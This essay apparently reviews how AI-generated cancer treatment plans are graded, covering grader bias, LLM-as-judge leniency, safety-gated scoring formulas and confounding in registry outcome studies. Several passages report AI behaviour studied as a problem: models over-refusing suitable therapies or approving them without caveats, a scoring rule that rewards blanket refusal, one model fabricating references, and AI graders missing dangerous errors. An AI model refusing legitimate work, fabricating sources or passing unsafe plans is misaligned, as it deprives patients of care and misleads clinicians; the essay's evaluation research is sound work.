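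This problem is probably worse in a study of 213 breast cancer patients at a hospital in Hohhot, China. In *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced oncologists to grade plans from DeepSeek V3.1, ChatGPT (GPT-5) and the patients' treating oncologists. DeepSeek's plans averaged 4.91, ChatGPT's 4.65 and the treating oncologists' 3.82.

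The prompt told the models to provide specific drugs, doses, treatment cycles, surgery, radiotherapy and precautions. The graders' criteria included doses, cycles, surgery or radiation where appropriate, supportive care and risk warnings, so the models had in effect been told most of the criteria, while the treating oncologists had written ordinary notes in the patient's record. The graders also applied 2025 guidelines to patients who had started treatment between 2022 and 2024, so a doctor could lose points for not using a treatment that guidelines didn't yet recommend. The models' files didn't cover cost, insurance or drug availability, all of which can limit what a doctor prescribes. Li, Yu and colleagues accept that the scores reflect agreement with guidelines more than feasibility.

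The study did not report how well the graders agreed or assess unsafe recommendations, but the graders' ratings of how similar the plans were offer a clue about serious errors. The lowest category was for pairs with completely different strategies in which one plan had a "clear fundamental error", such as a HER2-targeted drug for a HER2-negative cancer. The graders put 26 of the 213 pairs of ChatGPT and oncologist plans in this category, and 24 of the DeepSeek and oncologist pairs. The study did not report whose plans contained the errors. If most were the oncologists', that would strongly favor the models, but if even a third were the models', an average rating of 4.91 or 4.65 would be badly misleading.

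*An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates GatorOnco, a small model trained partly on patient records from the University of Florida that searches the NCCN guidelines as it writes. Five oncologists at the university graded plans for 79 patients without knowing whether an oncologist, GatorOnco or a general-purpose Llama model had written them. They scored five qualities separately, which makes it possible to see how much style contributes to a good grade.

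GatorOnco and the oncologists received the same average rating for safety (4.22) and similar ratings for correctness (4.09 and 4.11) and being up to date (4.04 and 3.98). GatorOnco was rated higher for readability (4.46 to 4.19) and completeness (3.91 to 3.52), which accounted for nearly all of its 0.136-point lead in the combined score.

Llama scored only 2.72 for safety, but it scored higher than the oncologists for completeness (3.77) and about the same as them for readability (4.22). If the graders had given only one overall score, Llama's completeness could have partly offset its poor safety.

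The graders also agreed least about the qualities that matter most for safety. Lyu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but usable with more than two graders) of 0.645 for safety and 0.626 for correctness, compared with 0.849 for completeness and 0.757 for readability. Judging by the initials in the paper, two of the five graders had also helped annotate the patients' cases, so they may have recognized some of the oncologists' plans.

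Length can affect grades outside oncology too. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, answer length accounted for about 56% of the variation in total scores, and Gemini's lead over two other models disappeared after adjusting for it. Length correlated strongly with scores for comprehensiveness (0.84) but only weakly with scores for safety (0.21). Longer answers may deserve some of their advantage, since they can contain more useful information. But in *MedArena* (2026), which collected clinicians' preferences between models' answers, length made little difference after adjusting for other features. Bold text and lists still affected preferences, though adjusting for style hardly changed the models' overall ranking.

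Style can also reveal who wrote the answer. Krichevsky and colleagues asked three evaluators to compare doctors' answers to 70 questions about drugs with answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The researchers removed obvious giveaways, such as sentences in which the program called itself an AI, but one evaluator still correctly identified 69 of the 70 ChatGPT answers, and the other two identified all 70. The typical ChatGPT answer was 186 words long, compared with 77 for the doctors. Newer models may be harder to recognize. *Confidence without consensus* describes studies in which experienced reviewers did no better than chance at spotting AI-written text. But those studies used essays and research abstracts, which have similar lengths and layouts whoever writes them, whereas treatment recommendations can range from a one-line board note to a two-page plan with headings.

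Graders who can guess which plans a chatbot wrote may rate them lower because they distrust chatbots, or higher because they expect chatbots to be thorough. A study can check whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess the source of each plan, as Krichevsky and colleagues did.

### Plans in the same format

Popescu and colleagues dealt with the problem of style by putting every plan into the same format. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok to answer under seven headings in no more than 120 words. A senior oncologist then used the same headings to write up the treatment each patient had received.

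The models did not have the large lead they had in Split and Hohhot. The first reviewer's scores averaged 4.52 for the real treatments and between 4.37 and 4.48 for the models. The second reviewer was more lenient but also found no clear difference. Longer plans did not get higher scores. This would be expected if style explained much of the models' lead elsewhere, but the study used different models and far fewer patients, so it can't settle the question. Most of the patients also had advanced cancer, which often leaves fewer reasonable treatment choices.

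The matching was also imperfect. Ordinary notes don't list alternatives, missing information or the main concern, so the oncologist filled in those three headings after collecting the models' answers. The paper discloses that the first reviewer was married to the study's corresponding author. The second reviewer worked at the hospital that had treated the patients.

The study's most useful evidence on safety comes from a separate question that asked reviewers whether each plan was potentially unsafe. The first reviewer flagged seven of the 135 plans: two each from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and one real treatment. She had scored all seven at least 3 out of 5, so a plan could get an acceptable score on the main scale and still raise a safety concern. The second reviewer flagged only the same real treatment. The reviewers gave the same answer for 95.6% of the plans, mainly because both considered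 nearly all of them safe. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.24. With so few flags and so little agreement about them, the study can't show which source was safest.

Graders can also miss errors they don't check for, even when the answers share a format. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, gave five doctors answers to 25 of their own clinical questions, none of them about cancer. For each question, a human researcher and three AI programs each wrote an answer, all in a similar layout, length and style. The doctors rated the human answers slightly higher for reliability and clarity, though the difference in overall scores could be due to chance. One of the programs, OpenAI's o1, made up 65% of its references, but this had little effect on the doctors' satisfaction with its answers. That model is now old, but the result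 is a reason not to treat a high rating as proof that someone has checked the details.

### Models as graders

Specialists' time is expensive, so some researchers use another language model to grade the plans, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". They can then grade thousands of plans, but the grading model can have its own biases.

*Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors* compared human and AI grades of treatment plans from o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Three sarcoma specialists, two surgical residents and a model from Mistral scored how closely the plans matched a German board's decisions for 65 patients. The human and AI grades had a weighted kappa of 0.647, and both were higher for o1. The five people agreed closely with one another, possibly because the question was narrow, but it is unclear whether their reported agreement was measured before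 or after they discussed their larger differences.

The Mistral model gave full marks to 29.2% of o1's plans, compared with 53.8% from the human graders. But it also gave slightly fewer low scores, which matter most for safety. It gave 3 or less to 40 of the 130 plans, compared with 45 from the human graders, and unlike them it gave no plan a 1. Both sets of grades measured agreement with the board, not safety.

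Other studies have found more lenient AI graders. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated 61 of 88 conversations about cancer treatment as "Strong", the top category. Two medically trained people rated the same conversations, and only 42 were "Strong" after their disagreements were resolved. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether models expressed appropriate uncertainty when medical questions lacked important facts. GPT-5.5 approved 16 of 50 answers that a clinician considered inappropriate, and rejected only one that the clinician considered appropriate. Three other AI graders also tended to be lenient, so combining their votes did not solve the problem.

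Some AI graders also favor longer answers much more than human graders do. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a standard increase in length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.2 for human graders and GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends putting the answers in random order, hiding which model wrote them, controlling their length and repeating the grading.

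*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking AI graders against physicians separately for each criterion, because a grader that agrees with them on completeness may not agree with them on safety. Specialists are still needed even when the criteria are detailed. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, de Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI plans for 72 patients using 1,147 criteria written for the individual cases. When oncologists analyzed the errors, they still found wrong or missing recommendations, outdated claims and overconfidence.

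### How to make ratings more informative

The board and the model should fill in the same form, with the same headings and word limit. The board should fill it in at its meeting, before anyone runs the model, so that nobody has to reconstruct the board's reasoning afterward.

*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* used a similar method. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits, each with a list of diagnoses and orders from one of two models or from the clinician who had seen the patient. They marked every item they disagreed with and added anything missing. This makes a long list less of an advantage, because every unnecessary item can count against it. The researchers decided in advance to treat the sources as equivalent if they differed by less than one disagreement per visit. That margin would be far too wide for cancer treatment,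 where one disagreement could be about a fatal drug.

The scale should also be *anchored*, meaning that each score has a concrete description. For Ruth, the patient with stage IIIA lung cancer, a 2 might mean that the plan would delay potentially curative treatment, and a 1 that it would rule out a cure. This would give graders less room to reward good writing.

Some studies give graders a reference answer. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), oncologists checked the automatic scoring of models' answers against the NCCN guidelines but were told not to question the guideline answer. This makes grading easier but has the same main weakness as concordance. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) offers a compromise for breast cancer boards. Graders first check whether each of the model's recommendations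 matches the board's. If one doesn't, they decide whether the treatment is real and whether it could still be appropriate for the patient. They also list anything the model left out.

Graders should judge separately whether each plan contains a critical error and, if so, how it could harm the patient. This judgment shouldn't be averaged with readability scores, and safety-gated scoring is designed to prevent that. Researchers should publish the number of harmful plans from each source, including the board.

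Researchers should also publish the scores each grader gave before any discussion. A consensus score can hide whether two experts independently noticed the same danger or one persuaded the other. Clearer questions won't eliminate disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases on a large medical test, even though they only had to decide whether an answer met a specific criterion. Statistical methods can correct for some grader error, but only if the original scores are available.

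Researchers could test the graders by adding a few plans with known dangerous errors, such as a drug that is unsafe given the patient's kidney function. If the graders missed half of these, a low count of harmful plans from the model would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

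## Scores that fail a recommendation for one dangerous error

Suppose Ruth also has severe kidney disease. An AI plan identifies her stage correctly, requests the missing tests, puts surgery and drugs in a sensible order and explains everything clearly. It also recommends a full dose of cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that could destroy her remaining kidney function and kill her. If graders give the plan full marks for those four qualities and zero for drug safety, it averages 80%, while a hurried but safe board note might average 72%.

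The AI plan has the higher score, but no doctor should follow it, because good staging and clear writing don't make the cisplatin less toxic. Safety-gated scoring is meant to fail a plan like this even when its average score is good. The same applies to the nivolumab recommendation that Viculin and colleagues found in Split, where the models also had high scores.

### Averages, caps and gates

A *compensatory* score lets high marks in one area make up for low marks in another. The usual example is a weighted mean:

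$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i q_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the plan's score for one quality, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight of that quality. A *non-compensatory* score doesn't allow this trade for some errors. Let $E$ be 1 if the plan contains a critical error and 0 if it doesn't. A *cap* limits the score of a plan with a critical error to some maximum $c$, and a *gate* reduces it to zero:

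$$S_{\text{cap}} = \begin{cases} \min(S_{\text{mean}},\, c) & \text{if } E = 1 \\ S_{\text{mean}} & \text{if } E = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{gate}} = S_{\text{mean}} \times (1 - E)$$

A cap of 0.40 lowers the score of Ruth's AI plan from 0.80 to 0.40, and a gate lowers it to 0. The board note's score stays at 0.72 under both rules.

Giving safety a larger weight is a poor substitute for failing a plan over one dangerous error. Weighting alone would bring the AI plan down to 0.40 only if drug safety made up 60% of the total score. Every plan without a drug error would then score at least 0.60, even if it was useless in every other way.

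Subtracting marks for errors has a similar weakness. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives an answer 1 for each criterion it meets, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria would score 90 out of 100 if it omitted the tenth and 85 if it made an error on it. The study also reports error rates separately, which makes serious problems easier to see. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately for the same reason. Under its weights, an answer with zero for medical safety and full marks for everything else would score 1.67 out of 2.

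*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of a cap. In an imaginary clinic, an AI agent acting as an anesthetist writes a risk assessment before surgery. Specialist agents write their own assessments, and another agent compares them with the anesthetist's. The score weights coverage of the specialists' risks at 30%, critical items at 30%, correctness at 20%, and priorities and actions at 10% each.

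One possible critical item is past treatment with bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs vulnerable to the high oxygen levels used during general anesthesia. If the assessment misses one major item, its critical-items score can't exceed 0.40. With this cap alone, an otherwise perfect assessment that covered nine of ten risks but missed a critical one would still score 79 out of 100, which counts as "Medium" agreement. A second cap therefore limits the total to 69, the top of the "Low" band, and a human must review the case.

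### A gate for lung cancer questions

Some cancer researchers use the idea of "safety-gated" scoring under other names, though they don't yet seem to use that term for their own scoring. *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses* (Ruíz Núñez, 2026) proposes "critical safety flags" that would fail an answer to a patient about diet or supplements. The proposal is conceptual and has no test results.

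*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a full gate for non-small cell lung cancer, the type Ruth has. The name stands for grounding, adequacy, perturbation and safety. An AI agent wrote 1,691 scoring criteria for 92 questions, using the NCCN lung cancer guideline and the research behind it. The questions range from simple facts to decisions the guideline doesn't directly address, such as how to manage a lung nodule during pregnancy.

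Each question has about 12 criteria for what a good answer should contain and about seven for what it should not. GAPS divides bad content into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Irrelevant or too general to help | Small penalty |
| S2 | A factual error that doesn't change the recommendation | Larger penalty |
| S3 | An inferior treatment, such as a second-line drug when a first-line drug is clearly right | Larger still |
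| S4 | A dangerous recommendation, such as a contraindicated drug or a wrong dose | Score becomes 0 |

The score starts with the credit for the good content, subtracts the penalties, and divides the result by the maximum credit:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i - \sum_j \lambda_j g_j}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In this formula, $h_i$ is 1 if the answer meets good criterion $i$, and $g_j$ is 1 if it triggers bad criterion $j$. The $w_i$ are weights and the $\lambda_j$ are penalties. Results below 0 become 0, and any S4 error makes the score 0 regardless of the formula. Suppose an answer meets 9 of 12 equally weighted criteria and makes an S3 error whose penalty equals the weight of one criterion. It scores (9 − 1) / 12, or 0.67. If the error were S4, the answer would score 0 even if it met all 12 criteria.

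Chen and colleagues tested five models from 2025. GPT-5 averaged 0.72 on factual questions, 0.68 on treatment decisions with clear evidence and 0.45 on decisions with sparse or conflicting evidence. The other four models each scored below 0.35 on the last group. GPT-5 made almost no S4 errors in any of the three groups, so the gate can't explain much of its decline. Its scores presumably fell because its answers left out more of the required content.

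Claude Opus 4's S4 rate rose from 3.3% on the factual questions to 25% on the hardest ones. These percentages appear to count criteria, because 25% of the seven hardest questions is not a whole number. Those questions have 16 S4 criteria in total, so the model triggered four. Because no question has more than three, the gate gave a zero to between two and four of the seven answers. Seven questions are far too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the share of dangerous answers can be much larger than the share of criteria triggered.

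GAPS also includes questions that contain a false statement, such as a claim that a patient has already started a dangerous drug. An answer that accepts a dangerous premise counts as an S4 error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score on treatment decisions fell from 0.62 to 0.33 when the questions contained misinformation. These questions are useful because real case files also contain mistakes.

The gate has two large gaps. First, it can only detect errors on its list, which has about two S4 criteria per question. Some questions have none, so an answer to one of those questions could recommend a fatal dose without triggering the gate. Second, the list consists of things an answer should not say, so most errors of omission can't trigger the gate. If a model offered Ruth palliative chemotherapy and never mentioned surgery, the answer would lose credit for missing content but might not score zero,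 even though following it could take away her chance of a cure.

### Safety scores that are still averages

Some tests have "safety" or "gate" in the name of their score but still let good answers offset dangerous ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, introduce CSEDB, a test with 2,069 questions from 26 hospital departments. It has a "Safety Gate" of 17 measures and an "Effectiveness Gate" of 13. Thirty-two specialists revised the questions and wrote the standards for judging answers.

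Seven senior clinicians, including one in oncology, set the weights. They rated the risk behind each measure from 1 to 5 and reached agreement after three rounds. Nine of the safety measures got the top weight of 5, for immediate danger to life. These include absolutely contraindicated drugs, lethal drug interactions and ignored severe allergies. No effectiveness measure has a weight above 3.

The total, however, is a weighted mean. A model that recommends a lethal drug combination in one question loses 5 weighted points, while a model that gets that question right but misdiagnoses common diseases in two others loses 6. If their other answers are equally good, the first model ranks higher.

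The six models averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness, and their scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios than in ordinary ones. Their weakest areas included contraindicated drugs, dose calculations, lethal interactions and severe allergies, so a rule that actually failed a recommendation for one such error could have changed the results considerably. The best model, MedGPT, scored 0.912 for safety. Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, is the first affiliation listed on the paper, so researchers without a stake in the result need to confirm it.

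*OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety score designed specifically for cancer treatment. A molecular tumor board (MTB) chooses drugs based on the genetic changes in a tumor. The test gives a program an invented lung cancer case with a proposed therapy, which the program must label "Supported", "Unsupported", "Partially Supported" (reasonable, but an oncologist should review it for this patient) or "Insufficient Information".

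Of the 500 cases, 200 have a suitable therapy and 300 contain an error. There are 60 cases of each kind of error: a drug that doesn't fit the genetic change, a drug with support only in another type of cancer, a genetic change that doesn't justify treatment, missing critical information, and a suitable drug recommended without an important caveat. The first three kinds make up the 180 unsupported therapies. The Safety Score is a weighted sum of six terms, worth 100 points in total:

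$$\text{Safety Score} = 30(1 - u) + 20r + 20m + 15d + 10g + 5c$$

Here $u$ is the share of unsupported therapies that the program approves as "Supported", and $r$ is an F1 score for how well it chooses cases to refer to a human. The other four terms measure how often it avoids the label "Supported" when information is missing ($m$), the drug is wrong ($d$), the genetic change doesn't justify treatment ($g$) or the proposal lacks a caveat ($c$). Ashrafi and colleagues chose the weights themselves. Changing each weight by five points didn't alter the ranking of the systems they tested, but good results on some terms could still offset a bad result on another.

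Suppose a program approves 36 of the 180 unsupported therapies. Then $u$ is 0.2, so the first term loses 6 of its 30 points, and the total is 94.0 if every other term is perfect. That requires all 36 drugs to have support in another type of cancer, because the formula has no separate catch rate for those cases. The program must also refer all 36 cases to a human despite approving the therapies. These conditions are unusual, but spreading the 36 mistakes evenly across the three kinds of unsupported therapy only lowers the score to 89.0.

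| System | Unsupported therapies approved, of 180 | Safety Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical: 36 mistakes, all with drugs for other cancers | 36 | 94.0 |
| MTB-AuditAgent, the best system tested | 0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval and instructions to verify evidence | 0 | 90.9 |
| Hypothetical: 36 mistakes, spread evenly | 36 | 89.0 |
| Hypothetical: every therapy labeled "Unsupported" | 0 | At least 80 |

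A program that approved one in five unsupported therapies could therefore score higher than the best system in the study, which approved none.

### Limits for the whole system

Giving a score of zero to any plan with a critical error fixes the problem for individual plans, but averaging these gated scores can still rank the more dangerous system higher. Suppose system A has an average quality of 0.92 before gating and makes critical errors in 4 of 100 cases, while system B has an average quality of 0.85 and makes none. If A's four dangerous plans would also have averaged 0.92 without the gate, its gated average is 0.92 × 0.96 = 0.883, still above B's 0.85. A would rank higher even with seven critical errors.

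This happens because a gate gives a potentially fatal plan the same score as a blank page, which is much better for a patient. Critical errors could instead score below zero, and in this example a score of −0.83 for each one would produce a tie. But the right penalty would depend on how much better A's other plans were, and enough good plans could still offset a dangerous one under any fixed penalty.

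A separate limit on the critical error rate avoids this trade. Evaluators would first reject any system above the limit and then compare the rest on quality. With a limit of 1%, system A would fail no matter how good its other 96 plans were. System B would meet the limit in this sample, although zero errors in 100 cases doesn't prove that its true rate is below 1%.

A system can also meet an overall limit on dangerous errors while making many of them in difficult cases. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, a study of abnormal cervical screening results, found unsafe major errors in 3.1% of answers to simple scenarios and 29% of answers to complex ones. A system tested mostly on simple cases could therefore pass, then make far more unsafe errors at a hospital that sends its complex cases to its board.

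Evaluators can score safety and quality separately instead of combining them into one number. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, two senior board members, who didn't know which model had written each plan, rated its agreement with the board and separately rated it as safe, potentially risky or harmful. A hospital can then use the safety ratings to set its own limit on harmful plans.

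### Deciding which errors are critical

With a gate, it matters a great deal whether an error is classed as serious or critical, and experts can disagree about where to draw the line. In GAPS, choosing a second-line drug when a first-line drug is clearly right is an S3 error, which lowers the score without failing the recommendation. That may be reasonable when the cancer is incurable, but for a patient like Ruth, an inferior choice could prevent a cure, which would make it a critical error under the definition used here.

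Ashrafi and colleagues tested how much experts agree on where to draw such lines. Two oncologists separately labeled 50 of the OpenMTB-Audit cases, chosen to include many difficult ones. One matched the test's labels in all 50 cases, and the other in 34. The second oncologist matched the labels for 19 of the 20 unsupported therapies but for only one of the ten cases labeled as having insufficient information, often judging that the available genetic evidence was enough to proceed.

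This suggests that experts can agree on some clear mistakes, even if they disagree about how much information a decision needs. A gate is easiest to defend for those mistakes. For disputed ones, sending the case to another expert makes more sense than giving the recommendation a zero. The oncologists weren't asked to rate severity, so their agreement that a therapy lacks support doesn't establish that they agree it could kill someone.

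The exact value of a cap is also partly arbitrary. In Clegg and colleagues' example, no fact about patients makes 69 the correct maximum, but "Medium" agreement starts at 70, so the cap keeps any assessment with a major miss out of that band. A cap of 60 would have the same effect on an individual case. The choice matters more when researchers average the capped scores, because a lower cap makes each critical error reduce the average more. Reporting the number of critical errors alongside the average makes the choice less important.

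### Whether gates reward refusal

A program can avoid every dangerous recommendation by recommending nothing, but a cancer patient whose treatment is missed or delayed can lose the chance of a cure.

The OpenMTB-Audit score rewards this kind of caution. Five of its six terms measure only whether the program avoids labeling a therapy "Supported" when it shouldn't. A program that labeled every therapy "Unsupported" would therefore get at least 80 points while rejecting suitable drugs for 200 patients. Four of the eight language model setups in the study scored below 80.

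Ashrafi and colleagues also report severe "over-refusal". Sixty cases had a suitable drug that an oncologist needed to review first, for example because the patient was very frail. The language models failed to assign the correct label, "Partially Supported", in 83.3% to 100% of these cases. MTB-AuditAgent, a rule-based program that doesn't use a language model, failed in 6.7%.

The term "over-refusal" is misleading here because it also covers cases where the model was too permissive. GPT-4o with a checklist got all 60 cases wrong. It rejected the drug in 29, which was too cautious, and approved it without the necessary caveats in 31, which was potentially dangerous. Those 31 approvals lowered its Safety Score by only 2.6 points, and its overall score was 90.1. The study tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old, so newer models may handle the distinction better.

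MTB-AuditAgent's advantage is also hard to interpret, because the same researchers created its rules and the test from the same evidence. When they removed the evidence for five genetic profiles, its accuracy on the 165 affected cases fell to 47.9%, because it labeled many suitable therapies "Insufficient Information". Ashrafi and colleagues consider this the right way to fail, and referring a case is better than guessing. But its Safety Score was still 91.7, and a score that barely changes when a program stops recognizing many suitable treatments can't show whether the program is useful.

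A score that fails a recommendation for one dangerous error doesn't have to reward refusal. GAPS gives an answer with no useful content a 0, the same as a dangerous one. The drawback is that a developer who tunes a model for the highest score has no reason to make it refuse when it is likely to be wrong.

The incentive depends on how many points a refusal earns. Suppose it earns 0.5, a good plan earns 0.9 and a plan with a critical error earns 0. If the chance of a critical error is $p$, recommending a treatment gives the higher expected score whenever

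$$0.9(1 - p) > 0.5$$

This is true for any $p$ below about 44%. A model tuned to this score could recommend treatments with a 40% chance of a critical error. To make refusal the better choice above a 1% risk, a critical error would have to score about −39. A separate limit on the critical error rate is easier to understand. A second limit, on unjustified refusals, would stop a system from meeting the error limit by refusing everything.

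Other medical AI benchmarks already penalize too much caution. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) gives zero to answers that contain a harmful factual error, don't engage with the question, or wrongly send a patient to emergency care. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, which tests diagnostic safety outside oncology, compares models with a policy of escalating every patient. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of 20 models, at 73.5, while Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, worse than escalating everyone. A cancer benchmark could similarly compare models with a program that always asks for more tests.

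Graders would still have to decide which refusals are justified. If Ruth's doctors had not yet sampled the swollen lymph node in her chest, a model would be right to call for a biopsy before recommending treatment.

### Errors that the scorer misses

A gate can fail a dangerous plan only if a person or model detects the danger. Many of these tests use another language model as the scorer, and it may miss the same errors as the model being tested. Clegg and colleagues point out that if the anesthetist agent and the specialist agents all overlook a patient's bleomycin treatment, the cap never applies. The assessment can then score highly for agreement, and the human anesthetist may assume that several checks have ruled out any critical omission.

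To reduce this risk, GAPS has three different models vote on each criterion. The result matched the consensus of five senior clinicians 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. This overall agreement is good, but it is weak evidence that the gate is reliable, because only about 209 of the 1,691 criteria (12%) are in the S4 class. The models could misjudge most of these and still agree with the clinicians on nearly 90% of all criteria. The share of true S4 errors that the models caught and the number of false alarms would be more useful.

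Agreement was lower in CSEDB, where DeepSeek-R1 was both the scorer and one of the models under test. On oncology criteria, its kappa with doctors was 0.42, while the doctors' kappa with one another was only 0.45. Three other scoring models produced nearly the same ranking, so DeepSeek-R1 probably didn't inflate its own scores by much. But similar rankings of average scores don't show that the scorer can identify a dangerous answer in an individual case.

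False alarms also do more damage with a gate than with an average. Suppose a scorer checks each plan for 20 possible critical errors and wrongly reports each one 1% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

About 18% of safe plans would score zero. Making the scorer less sensitive would reduce these false alarms but increase the number of dangerous plans that pass. It is therefore sensible to use the automated scorer to flag possible critical errors and have specialists confirm them before the gate applies. The specialists also need to check a random sample of unflagged plans, or they will never see the errors the scorer missed.

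Automated scorers, like human graders, need to be tested with planted errors. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends using errors that range from minor to life-threatening, to see whether the scorer can distinguish them. If the scorer will be used to reject dangerous cancer treatment recommendations, the planted errors should include harmful omissions as well as dangerous drugs, since a missing test or operation leaves no suspicious sentence for the scorer to detect.

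## Patient outcomes as evidence of safety

The safety of a treatment plan depends on its effects on the patient. Agreement with a tumor board, high grades from reviewers and a clean safety score are only predictions of those effects, and all three depend on experts, who can share a mistake. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons agreed that women with breast cancer needed a radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles under it and the nearby lymph nodes. Randomized trials later found that women lived just as long after smaller operations. A program that recommended smaller operations in 1960 would have had low concordance and poor ratings, even though its patients would have lived just as long.

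Patient outcomes could settle a disagreement between the program and a tumor board. If patients treated as the program advises live longer and suffer less, it matters little that the board would have chosen differently. Hospitals and cancer registries already record what happened to past patients, but those patients received the treatment their doctors chose, regardless of what the program would have recommended.

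### The Korean liver cancer registry

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 13,614 patients from a South Korean registry who were diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. The researchers asked ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, all since superseded, to choose the single best treatment for each patient. The models received the American and European guidelines from the time of diagnosis, the size, number and spread of the tumors, and the patient's liver function and performance status. They did not receive images or the tumors' location in the liver, which can determine whether a surgeon can remove them.

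Two liver specialists judged whether each recommendation fell into the same category as the treatment the patient had received. The categories matched for 31.1% of patients when ChatGPT made the recommendation, 32.7% when Gemini did and 26.8% when Claude did. The registry records treatments given, not board decisions, so some mismatches may reflect a patient's refusal rather than a doctor's disagreement.

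Yang and colleagues then compared how long matched and unmatched patients lived at each Barcelona Clinic Liver Cancer (BCLC) stage, where A is early, B intermediate and C advanced. They expressed the results as *hazard ratios*, the death rate among matched patients divided by the rate among unmatched patients. A ratio below 1 means that matched patients died at a lower rate.

| Model and analysis | BCLC-A | BCLC-B | BCLC-C |
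|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o, unadjusted | 0.626 | 1.091 | 2.271 |
| ChatGPT 4o, adjusted | 0.743 | 1.008 | 1.650 |
| Gemini 2.0, adjusted | 0.902 | 1.150 | 1.586 |
| Claude 3.5, adjusted | 0.849 | 1.058 | 1.483 |
| ChatGPT 4o, weighted | 0.847 | – | 1.513 |
| Gemini 2.0, weighted | 0.869 | – | 1.518 |
| Claude 3.5, weighted | 0.846 | – | 1.464 |

The adjusted figures come from a regression that accounts for recorded differences between patients. The weighted figures come from counting some patients more heavily so that the matched and unmatched groups resemble each other. Under every method, treatment that matched the model's recommendation was associated with longer survival in early disease and shorter survival in advanced disease.

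Yang and colleagues attribute the contrasting results for early and advanced liver cancer to differences between the patients, not to the quality of the models' advice. The ASCO Post's *HCC*, a news report on the study, quotes a less cautious passage from the paper, in which they write that the models "can help support treatment decisions for early-stage liver cancer".

Their data support the cautious interpretation. In early disease, patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation were younger than the others (an average of 60.1 years versus 63.5) and had healthier livers. In advanced disease, the matched patients had worse liver function than the unmatched patients, and their cancer had more often spread outside the liver (62.4% versus 23.7%).

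These differences arose because the doctors' choices and the models' recommendations depended to different degrees on the same patient characteristics. Cancer stage had the most influence on both. After stage, the doctors' choices depended mainly on platelet count and blood clotting, which worsen as the liver fails, while the models' recommendations depended more on tumor size, tumor number and invasion of the portal vein. Among early-stage patients, ChatGPT recommended surgery for 843 who instead received TACE, which delivers chemotherapy through the artery feeding the tumor and then blocks it. Many of them probably had livers too weak for an operation. The early-stage patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation were therefore more often those a doctor had judged fit for surgery.

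In advanced disease, ChatGPT often recommended drugs or best supportive care, which relieves symptoms without treating the cancer. Doctors often gave transarterial chemoembolization (TACE) to patients whose livers could still tolerate it. Patients counted as matches when their doctor and ChatGPT both chose supportive care, and many of these patients were presumably already close to death.

### How a useless match can look deadly

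*Confounding by indication* occurs when the features of a patient that lead doctors to choose a treatment also affect how long the patient lives. It can produce a large difference in survival even when the choice of treatment has no effect.

Suppose that 20% of advanced liver cancer patients with good liver function and 60% of those with poor liver function die within a year, whatever treatment they get. If patients with poor liver function are more likely to receive the treatment the model recommends, then patients who receive it will have a higher death rate, even though the treatment didn't cause the difference.

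| Liver function | Matched patients | Deaths | Unmatched patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Poor | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| All | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation die 1.86 times as often as those whose treatment did not, even though following the model harmed nobody. If healthier patients were instead more likely to match, the same numbers would make the model appear to nearly halve the risk of death.

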